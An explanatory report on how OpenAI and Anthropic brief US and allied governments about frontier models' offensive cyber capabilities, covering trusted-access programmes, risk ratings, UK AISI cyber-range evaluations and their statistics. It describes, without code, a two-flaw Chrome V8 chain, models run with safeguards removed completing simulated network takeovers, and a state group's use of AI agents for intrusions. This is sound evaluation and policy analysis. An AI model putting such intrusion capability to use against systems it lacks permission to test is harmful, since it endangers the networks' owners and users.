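# How AI developers brief governments and allied states on the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier models

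## The parties, the models and what is shared

On 21 April 2026 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for cybersecurity work, to about 50 cyber defence practitioners from across the US federal government. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that the company was also briefing state governments and starting to brief members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

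These briefings cover the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Offensive cyber capability means how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems or carry out the steps of an intrusion. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told governments about this capability, in some cases before a model's release. How much a government knows depends on whether its officials have only heard the developer describe a model, have run it themselves, or have tested it systematically.

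### Why one skill serves defenders and attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses such a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case that illustrates all three. OpenAI's researchers used one of its cyber models to study V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. V8's compiler wrongly skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, and an undefined value could come out as a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could assume that the position was within the list and omit the check that would have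 caught the error. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. V8 confines such damage to an isolated region of memory, and escaping it generally requires a second flaw, which the model also found. OpenAI reported its findings to Google, which fixed the vulnerability. An attacker who knew of both flaws could have used them for the opening stages of an attack on Chrome users.

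A defender and an attacker do the same work until the defender reports the flaw to Google. Defenders write exploits too, since a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is serious. This makes it hard for an AI developer to permit defensive use and block offensive use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from a thief who has copied it.

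Intelligence agencies are known to stockpile exploits for later use, but a flaw in an adversary's network may also exist at home. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One in *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* to expect a "real equity conversation". She meant that an agency exploiting a flaw abroad must also be able to defend American infrastructure against it.

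After a flaw is found, a defender still has to confirm it, tell whoever maintains the software, wait for a fix and get the fix installed, while an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has repaired. By June 2026, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with a single model, and the defenders' later steps had become the bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Much of the benefit that early notice can give a government is therefore more time to complete those steps.

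### Briefing, access and evaluation

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron, and an energy ministry, a network defence agency and a testing institute each learn of it in a different way.

In a briefing, the developer's staff tell the energy ministry that Heron has found flaws in a common operating system, and they may run a demonstration. The ministry then knows what the developer claims and can begin to plan by listing the power stations that run this operating system and asking how quickly their operators could install a fix. It does not know how often Heron failed before the demonstration worked, which results the developer left out, or how Heron would perform against the ministry's own equipment.

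The network defence agency gets access to Heron through an account its own staff can use. They can run the model on the agency's code and see what it finds. What they see depends on the version they have, because developers add safeguards to a model: training that makes it refuse harmful requests, filters that screen what users ask, and checks on accounts. If Heron refuses to write an exploit, the staff learn something about the safeguards but little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. Everyday use is also more likely to produce impressions than measurements, and the agency may have no sound way to compare Heron with last year's model.

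To evaluate Heron, the testing institute's researchers choose tasks, such as an attack on a cyber range (a simulated network that touches no real systems), run the model many times with its safeguards reduced or removed, and count the successes. They can then report how often Heron succeeds and how it compares with other models without relying on the developer's word, though the rate may differ against a live network with a security team watching it. Errors in the set-up can also affect the results. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on its hardest range, a misconfiguration placed them further inside the simulated network than the researchers had intended.

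Real arrangements are less clear-cut. The officials at OpenAI's April event received a briefing, and those who wanted the model had to apply for it separately. Axios also reported that the US National Security Agency was "testing" an Anthropic model that month, which could mean a formal evaluation or a trial on the agency's own work. Some organisations receive only a model's output. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which security firms run the model and their customers do not. A government department that hires such a firm could receive a list of flaws found by a frontier model without having access to the model.

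### The government bodies

The US civilian bodies that come up most often in connection with AI and cyber risk are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models for the Commerce Department. CISA defends civilian federal networks and helps protect critical infrastructure. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had briefed senior officials at both on the offensive and defensive uses of its Mythos Preview model. The official's account does not establish that either body had run the model. CAISI would use the information to test the developer's claims, while CISA would use it to get systems defended.

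The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects classified and military networks, so it has two reasons to be interested in a new way of finding flaws. Under Executive Order 14409, its director also judges which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, coordinates US cyber policy.

Britain divides the work in a similar way. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, often before release, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the public-facing cyber defence arm of the country's signals intelligence agency. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes, a partnership between states with no single office that could receive a model. A report that a company "briefed the Five Eyes" therefore does not specify which agencies in which of the five countries received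 the briefing, or what they were told.

### The models

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5 is the public version. It passes questions about cybersecurity to a different model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that safeguards strong and precise enough for such a model did not yet exist. Anthropic dealt with this by blocking dual-use cyber work in Fable 5, including harmless requests.

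OpenAI adds the word "Cyber" to the names of its specialised versions and calls its general models Sol or Astra. Sol was the flagship in June 2026, but by the GPT-6.2 generation Astra had replaced it and Sol had become the cheaper model for everyday work. OpenAI rates cyber risk on its own scale, where Critical is above High. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. According to AFP, the rollout began on 3 September. GPT-6.2 Astra also meets the Critical threshold, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*.

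| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected organisations only; no public release |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI | Vetted defenders in the highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Vetted partners that already had Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | The public, with cyber work blocked |
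| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | A small group of partners at first, at the US government's request |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Selected customers at first, then general users with standard safeguards |
| By 30 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | General users with standard safeguards |

### The restricted-release programmes

Both companies release their more capable or less restricted models only to vetted defenders, a practice known as trusted access. Government agencies can also get models this way, on terms similar to those for companies.

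Anthropic first limited access to a closed list of organisations. It launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members received the Mythos Preview model itself to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Axios reported that at least two recipients were in the federal government. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare bodies. It chose them by how much harm an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements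 before using the model.

OpenAI put more weight on checking the user. It started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February, with identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route for teams that needed more permissive models. In April it set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software without its source code, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. On 30 April the company committed to extending the programme to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

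In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products, and in August it gave Daybreak two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, removes the filters that screen cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cyber work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and only 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, because its training still makes it refuse after the filters are removed. These are OpenAI's own figures and measure willingness more than skill, but they imply that an agency with only Blue access would learn little from using the model about how well it can attack.

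OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, requires legal attestations and reviews the intended use. Since 1 September it has also required hardware security keys for individual accounts. Individuals can apply only for Blue, approved businesses can get Red, and governments have their own application form. OpenAI has tightened the conditions for stronger models. By the end of November, it offered GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals only under Red, and its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needed a further approval.

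Anthropic moved towards a similar structure on 6 October, when it split its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements:

- Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organisations. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission. A government team must name its lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and offer evidence of competence such as professional certificates.
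- Specialized Access covers the testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for at most 25 users in an organisation. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Critics question both the security of such programmes and the limits they place on defenders. Hayden Smith, a co-founder of the software security company Hunted Labs, told Defense One in April that Mythos could well reach hostile governments "even with deep vetting". By November, some security researchers were complaining that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. These are practitioners' judgements, made without measurements of how often vetting fails or how much defensive work the limits prevent.

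The published terms of both programmes limit users to systems they own or have permission to test. An intelligence agency's operations against a foreign network fall outside those terms, so an agency would need a separate agreement to use a model for them. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, so the government also helps decide who else gets access.

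## How offensive cyber capability is measured before governments are told

The developer is the first to assess a new model and can test it during training. Government institutes then test some models, by agreement with the developer and often before release. An official in a briefing may hear both sets of results, which may come from different tasks and even different versions of the model.

### What OpenAI means by "High" and "Critical"

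OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. Under the revised definitions, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones.

OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it can either develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* describes the level differently, as the automation of whole cyber operations or of finding and exploiting significant vulnerabilities. The difference matters to an official who hears only the word "High", because under OpenAI's wording a model that helps a skilled intruder can qualify even if it could not carry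 out the intrusion alone.

A Critical model does not need a skilled intruder. According to the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand, a model can reach this level in either of two ways. It can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

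Neither definition contains a number, and words such as "many", "hardened" and "novel" leave room for judgement. OpenAI's leaders exercise that judgement through a Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, though it had not established that the model met the Critical definition. That conclusion gives officials good reason to start preparing, but it is weaker than a Critical rating. OpenAI has since given that rating to several models, including GPT-6 Cyber and both GPT-6.2 models.

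The ratings also determine what OpenAI must do. It may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because staff could misuse it or someone could steal it. OpenAI therefore tightened its internal handling of Astra in August, before it had settled on a rating. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that month that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. If the definitions change, officials will need to know which version a rating refers to before they compare a new model with an old one.

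### The evidence behind a rating

Outside companies supply some of the evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. One of them, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware and sorts its challenges by difficulty:

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
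| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. Either the difficulty labels fit AI models poorly or each group has too few challenges to give a reliable figure. On a second set, which tests whether a model can plan a whole attack and recover when a step fails, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On the third, a set of short, well-defined tasks, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 "at least once". This measure is more generous than an average because one success in several attempts counts, so a briefing that compared it with another model's average would exaggerate the gap.

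OpenAI can also point to flaws its models have found in widely used software. In November it said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classed as high severity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* adds that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Mozilla's classification gives the Firefox figure some outside support. But the first route to Critical requires the model to work with no human intervention, and the totals do not show how much of the work the researchers did.

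Refusal rates do not measure a model's hacking skill, because a model can become better at refusing and at hacking at the same time, as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government worried about criminals using the public version still needs that figure.

Anthropic shows how dangerous it considers a model most clearly through its release decisions, such as withholding Mythos Preview from the public and blocking cyber work in Fable 5. These decisions partly serve as a threshold, since more capable models get stricter terms of access. However, they give officials less to check than a written definition would. OpenAI, for example, defines two ways a model can reach Critical, and an official can check whether a test result shows either one.

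Sceptics have questioned whether Mythos Preview deserved such treatment. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, which compiled the public evidence, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The first point casts doubt on the idea that Mythos Preview was uniquely capable. The second is weaker, because GPT-5.5's safeguards could have prevented a catastrophe, or attackers might not yet have learned to use the model.

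### The CAISI agreements

Governments that want their own evidence need access to the model. In the United States, CAISI gets access through agreements with developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

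The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release and carry out related research. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. NIST does not break down the total, which may include repeated tests of one model and tests unrelated to hacking. The total therefore does not show how often CAISI measured offensive cyber capability in time to affect a release.

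Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. The results are closer to a measure of the model's full ability, and of what someone who stole it might be able to do, but they overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

Evaluators from other agencies may also take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists CAISI convenes from several agencies. An agency can therefore learn about a model from its own expert on the taskforce as well as from the developer. NIST does not list the members or describe how results pass from them to senior officials, so an agency's seat on the taskforce would not prove that its leaders knew about a particular model.

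Developers also receive information from governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's risk assessments draw, where appropriate, on feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies. This should improve the assessments, but it makes agreement between OpenAI and a government agency harder to interpret. If OpenAI revised its rating after hearing CAISI's results, its agreement with CAISI would not be independent confirmation of those results. An official would want to know whether OpenAI had reached its view before CAISI reported.

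### The Last Ones

UK AISI publishes more detail than CAISI's announcement does, and its tests show that evaluators have had to keep replacing their measures. Many of its earlier tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later.

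The institute also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the trend. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt, so these tasks cannot measure the upper limit of its ability.

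Each of these tasks is also self-contained, whereas an intruder in a real network has to combine many steps and recover from mistakes. UK AISI tests for this on its cyber ranges, where it has experts arrange each network's weaknesses into a chain that starts just after an intruder has gained entry. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

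In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. UK AISI noted that the model got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure did not show whether it could attack the industrial part.

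In May the institute reported on a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview had improved without a change of name, so a government briefed on it in April could have had outdated information by May. Officials need to ask which checkpoint a result came from.

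### What ten attempts can show

The April and May counts alone don't show that Mythos Preview had become twice as good at attacking networks, though an official who compares them might conclude that it had.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's long-run success rate. An exact 95% interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably consistent with the observed result. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so any rate between 26% and 65% is consistent with both results.

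Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to compare the counts directly. Fisher's exact test does this by calculating how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. Together, the checkpoints succeeded in nine of 20 attempts.

1. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 attempts succeeded.
2. In 31,060 of those, the April checkpoint has three successes or fewer.
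3. In another 31,060, the May checkpoint has three or fewer.
4. Adding these gives 62,120, which is about 37% of the total.

Two equally capable checkpoints would therefore produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time (p = 0.37). Researchers commonly look for a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established. If each checkpoint made 40 attempts at the same success rates, giving 12 successes against 24, p would fall to about 0.01.

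The May checkpoint may still be better than the April one, and this is more likely because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the April one had not. The number of steps completed in each failed attempt would also help show whether it improved, since a model that stops at step 31 has done much better than one that stops at step 5, but neither adds to the count of finished attempts.

A result of 3 out of 10 still establishes that the model can complete this attack without help. For defence planning, that may matter more than the exact rate, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, that chance is about 30%. These figures apply to an attacker nobody is watching, since a defender on a live network who noticed the first attempt could block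 the others.

Ranking models requires more caution. The same test again gives p = 0.37 for GPT-5.5's 3 out of 10 against the newer Mythos checkpoint's 6 out of 10, so an official could not use The Last Ones to decide whether one of these models needs tighter controls than the other.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI built its next large test, Zero Energy, without the kind of route that the builders of The Last Ones had left for the model to find. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed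 or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. The evaluators told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no other guidance.

The reviewers found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet for this detail. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Two models solved it the first time the institute used it.

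UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The table shows these results alongside those from the earlier ranges, with intervals calculated as above.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
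|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
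| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None | Depends on the number of attempts |

Neither Mathur nor Help Net Security gives the number of attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol made, but even if it made only three, chance alone would place all three failures with that model just once in 455 times. An official can therefore be confident, unlike on The Last Ones, that the newer models do better under the test's conditions. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes UK AISI's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

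Both Astra models succeeded every time, so they have to be compared on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 are from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. News reports also compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the range, but as Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with constructing it. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy that would allow a fair comparison.

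UK AISI has not yet reported testing models from any developer other than Astra's on Zero Energy. Mythos Preview's results come from easier ranges and don't show how it would have done on Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine therefore had no direct comparison when it concluded from the results that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network, though that may be true.

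### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

Several features of the test made the models' task easier than an attack on a well-run company. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. No security staff were watching the network, so the models faced no consequences for activity that a human defender might have noticed. The evaluators had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The set-up error that Mathur described also gave the models a head start, although they still had no login details.

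Other features may have made it harder. The network was small and lacked the cloud services, real users and forgotten old systems that give intruders more possible ways into a company's network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, suggested that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

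UK AISI says its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by The Jakarta Post, because a success proves an ability but a better set-up might reveal more of it. Larger budgets, better software around the model or human direction could all improve the results, and the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them by experiment and build their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. This supports treating the result as a minimum for the models' skill, but not for the harm they would do in practice, which safeguards and alert defenders could reduce below what the range suggests.

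Thesis9 reports that the institute considers the results to support OpenAI's Critical rating because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. This closely matches the second route to Critical. The set-up error weakens the match slightly, because an end-to-end attack includes getting into the network and the models began with some of that work done. In the next version of the range, UK AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

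Timing affects how useful such a test is to a government. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. If those dates are right, the institute had its results a few days before the launch, and the public learned of them two weeks after the launch. A few days is enough to warn ministers and the NCSC, but it leaves little time to repeat a surprising result or correct a fault in the range. Money would have been less of an obstacle, since another 28 runs, bringing the total to 40, would have cost roughly $4,700 at the median of $168 a run.

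### What classified tests could add

Zero Energy is a fictional company whose design is public. A classified test could use a copy of a real network, such as one that carries military orders or controls a dam, without revealing its weaknesses to the public. Officials would learn whether the model threatens the systems they are responsible for, while results from a range built for publication can only suggest the answer. An agency could also have its own security team monitor the network to see how soon they notice the model.

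Intelligence agencies know things about adversaries that a public institute may not, and this can help them judge how serious a test result is. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a common router. The model's success rate doesn't show whether a hostile state is already exploiting that flaw, but an agency may know. If the state has been exploiting it for two years, the model has given that state nothing new, though it could still help less skilled criminals. The result is far more serious if the state has been trying to get into those routers and failing.

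NIST confirms that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, but it does not describe any such test. The NSA has a classified benchmark for the review under Executive Order 14409. Outsiders cannot check which systems these tests imitate, how many times the evaluators ran each model, or whether they tested the version the developer released. They also cannot look for mistakes. UK AISI disclosed the error in Zero Energy, so readers can allow for the models' head start. If a classified test had a similar fault, people without clearance, possibly including the developer's own staff, would hear only the conclusion.

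## How developers brief federal agencies, Congress and state governments

Developers may talk to officials to warn them about a model before anyone outside the company has it, to demonstrate a product, or to get an agency vetted and signed up as a user. Anthropic and OpenAI did all three in spring 2026, and news reports called nearly all of it briefing. A warning before release gives officials time to prepare and perhaps to influence the terms of release, while a demonstration after the first customers have the model mainly helps an agency decide whether to apply for it.

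| Date in 2026 | Developer | Audience | Who had the model | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 29 March | Anthropic | Top government officials | Nobody outside, as far as is known | Warning |
| Before 7 April | Anthropic | Senior officials, including at CISA and CAISI | Nobody outside, by the company's account | Warning |
| 17 April | Anthropic | White House chief of staff and Treasury secretary | Selected organisations | Discussing how the government and the company would work together |
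| 21 April | OpenAI | About 50 federal cyber defence practitioners | Vetted defenders, for one week | Demonstration and enrolment |
| After 14 April | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee | Selected users of each model | Informing Congress |
| 7 and 8 May | Anthropic | Chief information officers of federal agencies | Selected organisations | Advice on defence |
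| Mid-May | Anthropic | Members of the House Homeland Security Committee | Selected organisations | Informing Congress |

### Anthropic's warnings about Mythos

The public first heard of Mythos in late March, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft Anthropic blog post about the model, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". On 29 March Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Axios did not name the officials or their agencies, so the report does not establish that anyone responsible for defending a network had heard the warning by then.

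The warning combined a claim about the model with a forecast about attacks. Officials could check the claim by testing Mythos, but the forecast also depended on how soon attackers obtained a similar model and how quickly defenders repaired their systems. Anthropic had some evidence that attackers would use such a model if they could. In late 2025 it had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents against roughly 30 targets, with the AI handling 80–90% of the tactical work. But officials could not infer from that case when an attacker would have a model as good as Mythos.

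Anthropic briefed senior officials at CISA, CAISI and elsewhere on the model's "full capabilities". A company official told Nextgov/FCW that the briefings took place before any external release (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). If so, they came before even the selected organisations in Project Glasswing had the model.

Several outlets carried the same account, but they do not corroborate one another, because each got it from Anthropic. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and policy chief, later confirmed on the record that it had briefed the administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), but he is not an independent source either. The government's behaviour offers some indirect support. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary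 Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders in Washington and urged them to use the model to look for flaws in their systems. The meeting is consistent with advance notice to the Treasury, but officials could also have been reacting to the draft that had leaked nearly two weeks earlier.

It is unclear whether Anthropic showed these officials the model at work or only described it. The company told Platformer that it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but at launch it was not clear whether the government had accepted. Later in April, Axios noted reports that CAISI was testing the model.

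Discussion soon moved from the model's dangers to the terms of access. On 14 April Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed Cabinet departments under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". He wrote that the White House budget office was setting up protections so that agencies could begin to use Mythos, according to a Bloomberg story that the Miami Herald ran as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. He promised more information within weeks, but did not promise access or give a date for it. He also referred to a "modified version" of the model. Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos's full capabilities, and a modified version might do less, so agencies could not assume that the tool they received would match the briefing.

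Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The White House called it an "introductory meeting" and said they had discussed collaboration and "shared approaches and protocols", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source familiar with the negotiations expected the next steps to be about how departments other than the Pentagon, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, would engage with Mythos Preview. An adviser to President Trump said the purpose of the meeting was to hear Amodei out and work out which of the claims were true.

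### OpenAI's demonstration to federal practitioners

Most of the roughly 50 people at OpenAI's event in Washington on 21 April oversaw day-to-day cyber work in federal and national security agencies, according to Axios. They could judge better than a Cabinet secretary whether GPT-5.4-Cyber would help with their jobs, but they had less power to change government policy on it.

The speakers discussed the model's uses as well as its dangers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that the company's tiered release would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Sasha Baker, who leads the company's national security policy, said OpenAI hoped to work with departments on their most important uses of the model and to set up ways for sectors to share threat intelligence with each other.

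OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users a week before the demonstration, so "pre-deployment briefing" is only partly accurate. Agencies that had not yet applied did not have the model at the time of the demonstration, but it was too late for officials to affect whether OpenAI released the model or who could use it first. OpenAI could still adjust the later stages of the rollout, and it said on 7 May that conversations with federal and state security leaders had informed its approach to access.

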